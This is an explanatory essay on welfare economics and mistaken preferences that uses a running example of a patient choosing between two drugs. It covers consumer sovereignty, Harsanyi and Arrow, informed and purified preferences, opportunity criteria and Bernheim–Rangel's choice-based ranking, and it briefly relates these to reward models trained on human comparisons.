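# Combining people's preferences when some may be mistaken: welfare economics and reward models trained on human comparisons

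## Preferences, welfare and two ways of evaluating options

Welfare economics evaluates policies by how well people fare under them. Economists usually judge what is good for each person by that person's own preferences, a principle called consumer sovereignty. The principle is harder to defend when someone prefers an option only because they are mistaken, for instance about what a medicine does. An alternative is to ask several people, including the person concerned, what would be good for her, and to rely on what they agree on. Developers of artificial intelligence face a version of the same problem, because they train language models partly on people's comparisons of answers, and those people may be wrong. The developers use a reward model, a second model that learns from the comparisons to score answers.

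A medical example shows how the two approaches differ. Mira has to choose between drug A and drug B for the same illness. She prefers A because she mistakenly believes that it has no side effects. Her doctor and her sister both think that B would be better for her.

### Choice, preference, utility and welfare

Mira's choice is the drug she takes. Her stated preference is the one she reports to her doctor or in a survey, and it can differ from her choice if, say, the pharmacy has run out of A. A preference ordering is a ranking of all the options that is complete (she can compare any two) and transitive (if she ranks A above B and B above no treatment, she ranks A above no treatment). Gilardone and Baujard (2013), in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy*, point out that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into collective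 ones, attaches no fixed meaning to such an ordering. The ordering may represent what a person chooses, what would satisfy her desires or what would fulfil her. Leaving the meaning open is convenient for proving theorems, but B may well rank first by what would fulfil Mira even though A ranks first by what she chooses.

Utility is a number that represents an option's place in a person's preference ordering, with higher numbers for options the person prefers more. If the numbers are used only for ranking, the size of the gaps between them doesn't matter, so assigning 2 to A and 1 to B is equivalent to assigning 200 and 1. The gaps matter once the options include gambles. Suppose A has utility 1, no treatment has utility 0, and Mira is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of no treatment. B then has utility 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0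 = 0.4. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which conditions preferences over gambles must meet to yield such a scale.

Welfare is how well Mira's life goes for her, whatever she prefers. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists three candidates: the quality of a person's experience, the satisfaction of her desires, and having things that are good for anyone. Only the desire account ties welfare closely to preference, and its defenders often mean the desires a person would have if she knew the facts.

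Economists cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, a 2024 paper on measuring the effects of price changes, describes the standard method for purchases, which is to fit a random utility model to prices and market shares. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) writes the consumer's problem as

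v(p, y | ε) = max over x of u(x, y − pₓ | ε),

where x is the product, pₓ its price, y the consumer's income, and ε whatever differs between consumers that the economist does not see. Each consumer picks the product that gives her the most utility once she has paid for it. To see how prices reveal preferences, suppose that 60 per cent of patients buy A when the two drugs cost the same, and that buyers split evenly once A costs $4 more. Half of them must then value A over B by more than $4, and half by less. Nothing in these figures distinguishes a patient who knows about the side effects from one who does not.

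In surveys, people state their preferences directly, often as the amount they would pay for a change. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, describes how cost–benefit analysts add up these amounts across a population, and objects that willingness to pay rises with income. In his example, such an analysis can favour moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one because rich residents would pay more for them. Adding up what people would pay therefore does not measure total welfare, even if every respondent is perfectly informed.

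The preferences a survey collects can also differ from the ones an economist wants to measure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which include her moral and social concerns. It distinguishes both from elicited preferences, which are whatever a particular procedure collects. Mira might sincerely tell a researcher that she prefers drug A because it costs the health service less, but her answer wouldn't show which drug is better for her.

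### From individual preferences to a social ranking

The least controversial rule for combining preferences is the Pareto principle, under which society should rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, also mentions a stronger version, in which a change is an improvement if it benefits at least one person and harms nobody. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds an axiom for people who cannot rank every pair of options. If no individual considers one option at least as good as another, society should not consider it so either. This axiom makes almost no difference when everyone's rankings are complete, but it matters when some people are not confident enough to rank a pair, because the lack of a ranking is then also information.

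Welfare economists once followed Jeremy Bentham in adding up utilities. Sen recounts that in the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession that comparing one person's utility with another's had no scientific basis, which left the Pareto principle as the central criterion. Few policies pass this test, because most make somebody worse off. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a policy as an improvement if the winners could in theory compensate the losers. Manski calls such redistribution fictional, since nobody has to carry it out.

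An evaluator needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns individual preferences or utilities into one ranking for society, to rank options on which people disagree. Abram Bergson introduced a looser version in 1938. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, describes it as an arbitrary function of economic and other social variables, whose form each evaluator chooses according to personal ethical or political values. After Bergson, Kenneth Arrow asked which rules could meet some modest requirements using only people's orderings of the options.

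Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine two or more people's orderings of three or more options into a complete and transitive social ordering, whatever the individual orderings are. Arrow proved in 1951 that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions: it obeys the Pareto principle, it ranks each pair of options solely by how individuals rank that pair, and it has no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

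Sen took Arrow's result to show that preference orderings alone contain too little information to evaluate social welfare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if an evaluator can also compare welfare across people, some rules meet Arrow's other conditions, such as adding up utilities or ranking options by the welfare of the worst-off person.

John Harsanyi reached a sum of utilities by another road. Harsanyi assumed that each individual's preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that society's preferences satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

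W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

The premise about indifference implies that two prospects have the same social utility if they give every individual the same expected utility, so W depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between two prospects, each individual's expected utility is halfway between its values in the two prospects. W is also halfway between its two values, because society maximizes expected utility too. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. W must therefore be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking. If society also follows unanimous strict preferences, the evaluator can choose weights that are all nonnegative.

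This does not contradict Arrow's theorem. Harsanyi's theorem takes one fixed set of individual preferences, and any comparison between people is made through the weights. Suppose a clinic can stock only one of the two drugs for Mira and one other patient. Mira's utilities are 1 for A and 0.4 for B, as before, and the other patient's are 0 for A and 0.8 for B. If both patients have a weight of 1, the weighted sum is 1 for A and 1.2 for B, so the clinic should stock B. If Mira's weight is 3 instead, the sums are 3 for A and 2 for B, so the clinic should stock A.

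The three premises don't require the weights to be equal. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, an online essay, compares the result to a vote in which some people's votes count for more. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that someone choosing with an equal chance of ending up in anybody's position would maximize the average of everyone's utilities. Sen, among others, questioned whether these utilities measure welfare at all. Mira's 0.4 reflects which gambles she would accept, so a more cautious patient who would gain just as much from each drug could have a different number.

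A more basic limit here is that the theorem takes the utilities as given, so it doesn't determine whose estimate of them to use. Mira's utilities come from a false belief. If learning the truth about A would change them to 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B, B would win under either set of weights.

### Combining interests and combining judgments

In 1977 Sen separated two exercises that Arrow's framework treats alike. Interest aggregation combines information about what benefits each person. Judgment aggregation combines people's opinions on a shared question, and those opinions may be right or wrong. Gilardone and Baujard report that Sen objected to using one general framework for every problem of social choice, and that he thought Arrow's was particularly unsuited to aggregating interests.

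Suppose three people are to share $300, and the options are $100 each or $150 for two of them and nothing for the third. Two of the three prefer the unequal split, but a rule that uses only their rankings cannot reflect the fact that the winners gain $50 each while the loser gives up $100. The loser has a claim that a fair procedure has to weigh, and she isn't mistaken about anything. Now suppose three doctors vote two to one that a tumour is benign. The dissenting doctor loses nothing by being outvoted, but it matters whether she is right. It therefore makes sense to ask how reliable each doctor is and what evidence each has seen, which would be out of place when dividing the money.

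In what follows, a judge is anyone whose opinion about what is good for a person, themselves or another, is used in the evaluation. Mira, her doctor and her sister are all judges of Mira's welfare. Gilardone and Baujard reserve the word judgment for an opinion formed by careful reasoning, and people state many of their preferences without reasoning that carefully. Some formal models include several opinions about each person's welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, satisfactory rules in such models require comparability across opinions as well as across people, so the evaluator must know whether the doctor's seven out of ten means the same as the sister's.

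In practice, one ranking can contain both sorts of input. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) explores a reading on which a person's preferences over social states express judgments about how much changes matter to her own interests and to other people's. Her preferences may imply, for example, that moving from a hovel to a cottage matters more to a neighbour than moving from a mansion to a palace. If her other preferences imply the reverse, the reading attributes inconsistent judgments to her. This is a drawback of the reading, because the same combination of preferences would be unobjectionable as mere likes and dislikes.

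Mira's sister illustrates this mixture. When she says that B is better, she may be giving her opinion of what is good for Mira, or she may be saying that she herself could not bear to lose Mira early. An evaluator who wants to know what is good for Mira should count the opinion but not the sister's own interest, which belongs with its own weight in a calculation of everyone's welfare.

### Mira with false beliefs and Mira with true ones

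If the inputs are interests and only Mira's are at stake, the stronger Pareto principle combined with consumer sovereignty selects A, because she prefers it and nobody else gains or loses. If the inputs are the three judges' opinions about Mira's welfare, the Pareto principle does not rank the options, because Mira disagrees with the other two judges, but a majority vote would select B.

Some invented figures show what the doctor and the sister have in their favour. Patients live ten more years on A and twelve on B. B makes them drowsy for four of their sixteen waking hours, while A leaves them alert but damages the liver, which is the side effect Mira does not believe in. She thinks that A would give her twelve years as well. Let q be the worth of a drowsy hour compared with an alert one, so that q = 1 means drowsiness costs nothing and q = 0 means a drowsy hour is worthless. Measured in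 fully alert years, A is worth 10 and B is worth

12 × (12 + 4q) / 16 = 9 + 3q.

B is therefore better whenever q is above one third.

Suppose Mira values a drowsy hour half as much as an alert one. B is then worth 10.5 to her. She prefers A because she thinks it is worth 12, when it is actually worth 10. Her doctor can call this a mistake using only Mira's own values, because correcting the false belief while keeping her value of q reverses her preference. We can call B over A her corrected preference, meaning the preference that a judge thinks should replace her stated one. Segal and Zhou (2026), in *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, apply correction more widely, to preferences that people regard as wrong because they harm the person who holds them or other people, are socially inefficient, or are morally unacceptable.

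Another version of the case changes one belief and one value. Mira now accepts everything her doctor says about the liver, the ten years and the twelve, but she cares more about being alert than about living longer, and puts q at one fifth. B is worth 9.6 to her and A is worth 10, so she still prefers A. Her doctor and her sister put q at four fifths, which makes B worth 11.4, so they still think B is better for her. As before, consumer sovereignty selects A and the majority of judges selects B.

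But the doctor can no longer point to a false belief, because the three of them disagree only about q. No clinical trial of the two drugs will show how much an alert afternoon should count against two more years of life. Drawing on Sen, Gilardone and Baujard caution that an outside evaluator speaks from his own position and may replace a person's notion of her own good with his favourite one. The doctor's q, for example, may reflect the doctor's work of keeping people alive.

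Despite this argument, an informed Mira might still be mistaken. If welfare is the quality of experience, q is partly a fact about what her drowsy hours would be like, and she could predict it badly. A patient who had already lived with the drowsiness might know better. If a longer life is good for people whether or not they care about it, she could be wrong and no experience would reveal it to her. Both arguments rely on a premise that the misinformed Mira's doctor did not need. The claim about experience at least requires evidence that Mira herself would recognize as relevant. To accept that longevity is good regardless, she would have to give up the valuation on which she based her choice, and the fact that two other people share a different valuation is not yet a reason to do that.

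## What makes a preference mistaken

People might call Mira's preference for drug A mistaken because of her false belief or because of how little she values a drowsy hour. They also call preferences mistaken for several other failings. These cases differ in the standard used to identify the error and in whether the person herself would accept the correction.

### Kinds of mistake

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step in front of cars because they look left before crossing, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Such a visitor falsely believes that the road is clear. She wants to reach the other side alive, and we can say she chose badly without disputing that aim. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) quotes a definition of such mistakes from Bernheim's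 later work. A person makes a mistake if her picture of the options conflicts with information available to her, and if she would have chosen another available option without that error. The visitor meets both conditions, because a glance to the right would have kept her on the kerb. Mira meets them too if the leaflet in the box mentions liver damage. If nobody has discovered the damage yet, she has made no mistake in this sense, but B is still better for her.

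The visitor would thank a passer-by for pulling her back. Mira would also accept her doctor's correction if she understood it, but she might not believe the doctor. *Environmental Policy When People's Preferences Are Inconsistent, Non-Welfaristic, or Simply Not Developed* (Johansson-Stenman, 2002) gives several reasons why public information often fails to correct people. Many don't trust it, informing everybody is expensive, and nobody has the time and mental capacity to take in everything relevant. The claim that someone would agree if she knew the facts is therefore a prediction, and it can be wrong.

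Framing effects don't require a false belief. A frame is a way of presenting a choice that changes what people choose without changing the options. Suppose Mira would accept an operation if her surgeon told her that 90 in 100 patients survive it, but refuse if the surgeon told her that 10 in 100 die. Her choices fail the standard of consistency because the two descriptions are equivalent. Mira would probably agree that the wording shouldn't matter, but she might still not know whether to have the operation. Inattention is easier to correct when she overlooked something specific. If she stayed on an expensive insurance plan because she never opened the letter offering a cheaper one, her choice after reading the letter is a better guide to what she wants.

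Checking for consistency can also reveal that a set of preferences contains an error without showing where it is. Suppose Mira prefers A to B, B to a third drug C, and C to A, and that she would pay $1 to swap any drug for one she prefers. If she starts with A, she pays $1 for C, another for B and another to get A back. She is then $3 poorer and has the drug she started with. She would surely want to change her preferences, but reversing any one of the three would prevent the loss.

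In failures of self-control, a person's preferences at different times conflict. Suppose Mira's evening pill makes her feel sick, which makes that evening worse by 6 on her own scale, but makes the next day better by 10. Suppose she also gives future effects half the weight of present ones. On Sunday, the sickness and the benefit of Monday's pill are both in the future, so the pill is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to her and she plans to take it. On Monday evening the sickness is immediate, so the pill is worth 5 − 6 = −1 and she skips it. She would accept the correction on Sunday, and probably on Tuesday, but not on Monday evening, when it would affect whether she takes the pill.

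One reason to give Sunday's preference more weight than Monday's is that people sometimes ask others to restrain them. Johansson-Stenman notes that people commonly prefer to have their choices restricted, or want the government to choose for them, and asks why they would want this unless they thought it would make them better off. The argument is persuasive for someone who has asked for the restriction, but it doesn't apply to a smoker who has never wanted to stop. Even Mira might be too strict on Sunday, because she doesn't feel sick then.

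Some people adapt to deprivation by ceasing to want what they cannot get. A woman who grew up where girls left school at ten may sincerely not want more education, and she may be well informed about what schools teach. The history of her preference, which its critics appeal to, doesn't by itself show that she is mistaken. A keen hiker who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has also adapted, and few people would want to undo the change. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator needs a further claim, such as that education would be good for the first woman whether or not she wants it, or that she would prefer having had it. She would probably deny today that her preference is mistaken. She might agree after some years of schooling, but by then the schooling would have shaped her preferences as much as the lack of it did before.

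Finally, someone can be wrong about what is worth having. A man might refuse a painless cure because the appointments would interrupt his counting of the cars that pass his window. He understands what the cure would do, and he makes the same choice every day. An evaluator who calls him mistaken has to claim that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and the man has no reason of his own to accept that claim.

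Bernheim would defer to people's judgments about their ultimate aims, which he calls direct judgments, and let evaluators correct their indirect judgments, which are about the means to those aims. This matches many people's sense of when correction is legitimate, but the distinction depends on how the evaluator describes the aim. If Mira's aim is as many good hours as possible by her own valuation, her doctor can correct her choice of drug but not the value she puts on a drowsy hour. If her aim is a good life, that valuation is also a judgment about means, and her doctor can call it an error. An evaluator who describes people's aims abstractly enough can treat almost any disagreement with them as a correction of means.

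### Preferences as evidence

If people make all these mistakes, economists need a reason to keep using preferences to measure welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, offer one that doesn't equate welfare with satisfying preferences. Their argument has the following steps.

1. Cost–benefit analysts claim to guide policy so as to promote welfare. They measure welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied, and they infer the preferences from what people are willing to pay.
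2. People's preferences do not always concern their own interests.
3. Even self-interested people may prefer what is worse for them because they believe something false.
4. Welfare is therefore not the same thing as preference satisfaction.
5. When people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them.
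6. Welfare economics requires only this evidential connection, so it does not depend on any philosophical theory of well-being.

The misinformed Mira illustrates the third step. Surveys about the environment provide some evidence for the second. Johansson-Stenman describes a 1999 study by Russel and colleagues, who asked people to value a forest recreation area and varied the wording to make them think of private, social or ecological benefits. Afterwards, fewer than half said they had given much weight to the effects on other visitors. More than 80 per cent said they had given much weight to the forest's plants and animals, even when the wording had directed them to their private benefit. Johansson-Stenman says that people's reports of their own motives should be treated with caution. But if these reports are even roughly accurate, an analyst who treats the answers as a measure of the respondents'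 own welfare is also counting their concern for plants and animals.

To illustrate the fifth step with numbers, suppose that before hearing from Mira, an evaluator thinks A and B are equally likely to be better for her. If patients like Mira prefer the better drug nine times out of ten, whichever drug that is, her preference for A raises the probability that A is better to 90 per cent. If they do no better than chance, the probability stays at 50 per cent. If a misleading advertisement has made them prefer the better drug only one time in five, her preference for A makes it 80 per cent likely that B is better. In each case, the evaluator needs to know only how often such patients prefer the better drug, and does not have to work out a corrected preference for Mira. Her doctor's opinion then has the same standing as her preference, as evidence about how well her life would go.

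This view is appealing partly because officials can use it without first settling what well-being is. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* (2015), observes that policy-makers might want to remain agnostic on that question, and that they then need some other link between preferences and well-being. Hausman proposes that preferences are evidence of well-being whichever theory is correct.

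Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that the defence is incomplete until someone shows that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are in some other sense the best evidence available. Drawing on Sarch, Fumagalli argues that it is hard to show this without relying on a particular theory of welfare. To arrive at the figure of nine times out of ten, for example, a researcher would have to count how often patients had preferred the better drug. That means finding out which drug was better without using their preferences, which seems to require a view of what welfare is.

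According to Fumagalli, Hausman argues that economists need some notion of what is good for people, but not a finished theory. They know that health, happiness and enjoyment generally contribute to welfare, and they can use this knowledge to check whether people judge well. Fumagalli objects that such generalities don't help in the many cases where theories of welfare conflict.

Both are partly right, as Mira's two situations show. When she wrongly believes that A is harmless, nearly any theory of welfare implies that she is a poor judge of the choice, because liver damage shortens her life, reduces what she can enjoy and frustrates her own desire for more alert years. The evaluator then needs only Hausman's common knowledge. When she knows the facts and gives little value to drowsy hours, whether she has judged well depends on which theory of welfare is right. The evidential view therefore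 does not depend on any one theory, but it needs some claims about welfare, and it gives the firmest answers where the rival theories agree.

The two conditions also limit where the evidential view applies, and Hausman acknowledges that they often don't both hold. This makes the view harder to use in defence of cost–benefit analysis, which assigns values to things like forests and small risks of death. People often have other motives when valuing such things, or little experience of judging them.

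### Informed preferences

Fumagalli takes the opposite approach and defends the claim that welfare consists in satisfying the right preferences. He distinguishes three versions of this claim. In the first, welfare is the satisfaction of a person's actual preferences, the ones she happens to have when she chooses. In an informed-preference theory, it is the satisfaction of the preferences she can form from accurate information and careful judgment, and in an ideal-preference theory, of those she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability.

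Fumagalli rejects the first version because of the errors described above. He also considers ideal preferences untenable, and cites several philosophers' doubts about them. A Mira who knew everything and never reasoned badly would be so unlike the real Mira that what she wanted might have little to do with what is good for the real one. Supporters of informed and ideal theories reduce this problem by asking what the improved person would want for her actual self. A Mira who understood pharmacology perfectly might enjoy reading clinical trials all evening, but she needn't want the real Mira to do so. Even then, the real Mira might not accept someone so different from her as an authority on her life.

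Informed preferences must meet an information condition, which concerns the accuracy of what the person knows about her options, and a consistency condition, which concerns requirements such as transitivity. Both can be met to different degrees, and Fumagalli allows the required degree to vary with the person and the choice. Mira has to know that A damages the liver and roughly how many years it will take off her life, but not how it damages the liver's cells. On this theory, Mira's preference for A contributes to her welfare when she is informed, even if her doctor and sister would choose differently, but not when she is misinformed.

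One objection to the theory is that wanting something doesn't make it good for a person, however well informed she is. Johansson-Stenman similarly argues that although people may choose things because they are good, choosing them doesn't make them good. Fumagalli's main reply is that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to give people more of what matters for their welfare. Ill-informed preferences frustrate people's own goals, and intransitive ones expose them to a sure loss, as when Mira paid $3 to keep the drug she had.

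This reply is good evidence that informed preferences are a reliable guide to welfare, but much weaker evidence that welfare consists in satisfying them. Hausman and McPherson could accept all of it, because they too expect good judges to prefer what benefits them. Fumagalli adds that preference satisfaction may constitute welfare through other goods, such as the satisfaction a person feels when she gets what she wanted. But if the feeling is what ultimately matters, an evaluator should presumably go by the feeling whenever it and preference satisfaction diverge.

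In an example of Derek Parfit's, someone meets a sick stranger, hopes that he will recover, and never hears of him again. The stranger recovers. The hope was informed and came true, but it is hard to see how the person who hoped is better off. Fumagalli replies that most preferences are not like this, and that every theory of welfare has contested cases. That is a fair defence of using informed preferences in policy, but it leaves open whether an informed person could be wrong about what is good for her, and so whether Mira's doctor could be right about the drowsy hours.

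### Purified preferences

Any informed-preference theory also raises the practical question of how to identify informed preferences, since economists can usually observe only what people actually choose. Some behavioural economists try to recover informed preferences from these choices by removing the effects of error. Their critics call this preference purification. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that it assumes each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which the person's psychology distorts. They see no general reason to think such an agent exists.

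Suppose a canteen customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She knows how both taste and how both affect her health. Seeing the cake first makes her feel like eating cake. She hasn't made any errors in reasoning, so correcting errors would not reveal which one she really prefers. An economist who insists that she really prefers fruit assumes she has a preference that doesn't depend on how the food is arranged, and she may never have had one.

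Fumagalli presents the objection as a dilemma. If economists treat informed preferences as attitudes that people actually have, they lack psychological evidence that people have them. If they treat them as attitudes that people would have in some hypothetical situation, they have to explain why those attitudes matter for the welfare of people who don't have them. Sugden also objects that even if such preferences existed, economists could not reconstruct them.

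Fumagalli answers the first part of the dilemma by dropping the inner agent. The conditions of information and consistency apply to preferences, and an evaluator can check whether a preference meets them without a theory of the mental process that produced it. This seems right, and it removes the charge of bad psychology. But it doesn't settle which of the canteen customer's preferences, for cake or for fruit, is mistaken. Both meet the information condition, and consistency only rules out holding both at once.

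For conflicts like this, Fumagalli suggests that evaluators settle for a range. Suppose the customer would pay up to $3 for the cake when it is at the front and up to $2 when it is at the back. An evaluator can conclude that she gains from buying it for less than $2 and loses from buying it for more than $3, and leave the prices between $2 and $3 undecided. Bernheim and Rangel built a formal criterion on a similar idea, under which conflicting choices leave the ranking open unless a demonstrable mistake explains the conflict. Bernheim thinks people often weigh up the aspects of their experience only when they have to choose, so he doesn't assume that they already have a complete set of preferences.

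Fumagalli cites experimental work by Nielsen and Rehbeck from 2022, in which people were willing to revise intransitive choices once they noticed the intransitivity. This supports the consistency condition, because people seem to accept it as a standard for themselves. It cannot show that they already had the revised ranking, since they may have formed it while revising. That may not matter much to an evaluator, because a ranking that Mira works out after noticing her inconsistency is still her own, and it has a better claim to guide her treatment than one an economist worked out for her.

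Economists can also use evidence other than choices, such as eye-tracking to show whether a person looked at all the options and factual questions to show whether she understood them. Fumagalli adds that inconsistencies are rarely widespread enough to make reconstruction impossible. His critics point to choices such as how much to save, where people's behaviour supports several rates for discounting the future and the evidence doesn't show which is right. Reconstruction probably works more often for some decisions than for others. Eye-tracking and factual questions would reveal no problem with the canteen customer's choice, but they might quickly show that a patient had misread her survival rate.

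The objection is therefore much stronger against some corrections than others. We can say that the visitor in London made a mistake without positing an inner rational agent, because she already wanted to cross safely and would confirm this if asked. The same is true of Mira, who was misinformed. The objection is stronger when the way a choice is framed or a moment of weakness changes what someone wants, and the evaluator has to decide which of her conflicting preferences is the real one. The evaluator can ask her to reconsider or accept a range of answers, but an evaluator who picks one preference for her is relying on their own view of what is good for her.

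### The case for deference

The usual case for consumer sovereignty starts from the claim, made by John Stuart Mill in *On Liberty*, that ordinary people know far more about their own circumstances and feelings than anyone else can. Mira knows how much she enjoys her afternoons and what she would do with two more years, while her doctor knows these things only from what she tells him. She is therefore better placed to judge the value of a drowsy hour, at least once she has experienced a few. But the argument gives no reason to think she knows more than her doctor about the condition of her liver. It is also weaker for predictions, because knowing how she feels now doesn't tell her how she will feel after a year on B.

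Mill also argued that each person has the greatest interest in her own well-being. Mira bears the consequences of a bad choice, so she has more reason than anyone else to look into her options carefully. Other people who might judge for her may have their own interests. Her sister wants her company, and her doctor may want to avoid a complaint. But Mira can have an incentive to choose well and still lack the ability, and for small decisions the incentive may be too weak to make anybody read the leaflet.

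Both of these arguments rest on evidence, so contrary evidence can defeat them. If drug trials showed that patients systematically mispredict the effects of drowsiness, Mira's preference would count for less. The argument from autonomy, by contrast, is that Mira is entitled to run her own life, even if she does so badly. This gives her doctor a reason not to switch the pills without telling her, but no reason to believe that A is better for her. It is consistent for the doctor to think she is mistaken, tell her so, and still write the prescription she asks for.

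An evaluator can use corrected preferences without being committed to overriding people. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, makes this point about paternalism, by which he means interfering with people's autonomy without their explicit consent, mainly to make them better off. Supporters of informed preferences can oppose such interference because it often fails. The people concerned may know more about their own welfare than officials do. Supporters can also oppose it when it would succeed, because they value autonomy for its own sake. Fumagalli would accept a short compulsory cooling-off period before a major decision, but not a campaign of subliminal advertising.

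The separation is harder to maintain in practice. Fumagalli concedes that policy-makers who try to promote people's welfare as those people see it often end up promoting it as the policy-makers see it. An official who believes he knows what citizens would want if better informed can use that belief to justify whatever he already favoured. This is a reason to demand more evidence for a correction the further it departs from what people say, and to prefer corrections that the person can check for herself, such as the one about the liver.

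### Evaluating opportunities instead

Sugden draws a more radical conclusion from the trouble with purification. He argues that if people often lack stable preferences, economists should stop trying to satisfy preferences and instead ask what opportunities people have. On this approach, it is good for Mira to be able to choose whatever she might want and be willing to pay for, even if she wants different things on Sunday and Monday. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to decide which of her preferences is mistaken.

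Fumagalli explains that, under the criterion, one policy gives a person more opportunity than another if it offers her every option the other does, plus at least one more that she might conceivably want. A clinic that stocks A and B therefore gives Mira more opportunity than one that stocks only A. Sugden supports the criterion with an account of a "responsible agent", who identifies with all her own actions, past, present and future. She regards her Monday choice as hers even if she didn't want to make it on Sunday. He also addresses his recommendations to citizens as possible parties to an agreement, each with her own interests, rather than to an impartial planner who looks after everybody's welfare.

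Fumagalli's most damaging criticism concerns measurement. The criterion ranks two sets of options only if one contains the other, but most policies remove some options while adding others. Counting the options doesn't solve the problem. A clinic that stocks six brands of drug A offers more items than one that stocks A and B, but hardly more choice. To explain why B adds more than a sixth brand of A, we have to say that patients care about the difference between A and B, but Sugden wants to define opportunities independently of preferences. Sugden replies that economists don't need a direct measure, and that in competitive markets real income gives them much of the information they might want from it. Fumagalli answers that many policies apply where markets are not competitive.

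Fumagalli also doubts that more opportunity is always good for people. Extra options can make decisions more tiring, and some expose people to addiction. When people's choices affect one another, giving each person an extra option can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two neighbours share a well and can only use it sparingly, which is worth 3 to each. Then both gain the option of using it heavily. If only one does so, that neighbour gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets 1. Each neighbour does better by using the well heavily whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

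Self-control creates a related difficulty. On Sunday, Mira might want to let her sister make her take Monday's pill. Sugden gives no value to a present opportunity to restrict future opportunities, and he thinks cases where people need such restrictions are exceptional. Fumagalli thinks they are common and sees no reason to favour the self that acts over the self that plans.

Some of these criticisms assume what Sugden denies, because he gives opportunity priority over welfare. Examples in which people gain options but lose welfare don't refute him by themselves, though they show what accepting his view means giving up. Another of Fumagalli's objections is harder to set aside because it uses Sugden's own standard. Sugden wants to show each person separately that a recommendation is in her interest as she sees it. But he starts from the existing distribution of resources, and many people who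 are poor because of past injustice would reject agreements that leave that distribution in place. A policy that affects millions of people is also unlikely to be in the interest of all of them.

The criterion helps when a clinic can add a drug without removing another. If the clinic can stock only drug A or drug B, neither choice offers patients everything the other does, so the clinic still needs some way to judge which drug is better for the people who will take it.

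## Agreement across a person's own choices

A clinic that can stock only one of two drugs, A and B, has to judge which is better for its patients, but a patient may choose A when the drugs are presented one way and B when they are presented another. Sugden responds to such conflicts by no longer relying on preferences. Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) still relies on a person's choices, but only where those choices agree. If Mira chooses A over B however the clinic presents them, A counts as better for her, but if her choice depends on the presentation, the clinic leaves the two drugs unranked.

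### When one option is unambiguously better

A choice situation consists of a menu, which is the set of available options, and a frame, which Bernheim and Rangel call an ancillary condition. Their definition covers how the options are presented, such as which one is the default, and circumstances such as when the person has to decide.

Write C(X, f) for the options that Mira is willing to choose from menu X in frame f. Option x is unambiguously better than option y, written x P* y, if

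y is not in C(X, f) for any situation (X, f) in which X contains both x and y.

If x P* y, Mira never chooses y when x is available. She needn't always choose x, because she may like a third option better than both. Bernheim and Rangel assume that the data include at least one situation for every finite menu and that Mira is willing to choose something in every situation. The data therefore include a menu of just x and y, and if x P* y, she chooses x from it. If frames never affect her and her choices are consistent, P* is the ordinary ranking that economists infer from choices.

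The evaluator must decide which features are part of the options and which are part of the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if a planner made the choice instead. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. Someone's hunger when she eats lunch is also part of the option, but her hunger when she orders it is part of the frame. If the evaluator counted every detail of the occasion as part of the option, no option would occur twice, and a person's choices would give a planner no guidance.

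To see how the criterion works, suppose Mira knows the facts about A and B, and the clinic also stocks C, an older drug. C leaves her as alert as A does but gives her only nine and a half years. A is worth 10 to her, C 9.5, and B 9 + 3q as before, where q is the value of a drowsy hour. The clinic has two leaflets that give the same information in different orders. After reading the one that begins with years of life, Mira puts q at one half, so B is worth 10.5. After reading the one that begins with drowsiness, she puts q at one tenth, so B is worth 9.3. Her choices are as follows.

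| Menu | Years of life first | Drowsiness first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | A |
| A, C | A | A |
| B, C | B | C |
| A, B, C | B | A |

Mira never chooses C when A is available, so A is unambiguously better than C. She chooses B over A with one leaflet and A over B with the other, so neither is unambiguously better. B and C are unranked for the same reason. If the clinic has to drop a drug, it can drop C without making Mira worse off, but the criterion doesn't help it choose between A and B.

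The rule in effect treats the two leaflets as voters and applies the Pareto principle to them. Bernheim and Rangel prove this for cases where every menu can occur in every frame and the person's choices within each frame maximize some utility function. If x has more utility than y in every frame, she never chooses y when x is available, so x P* y. If x P* y, she chooses x from the pair in every frame, so x has more utility than y in each frame.

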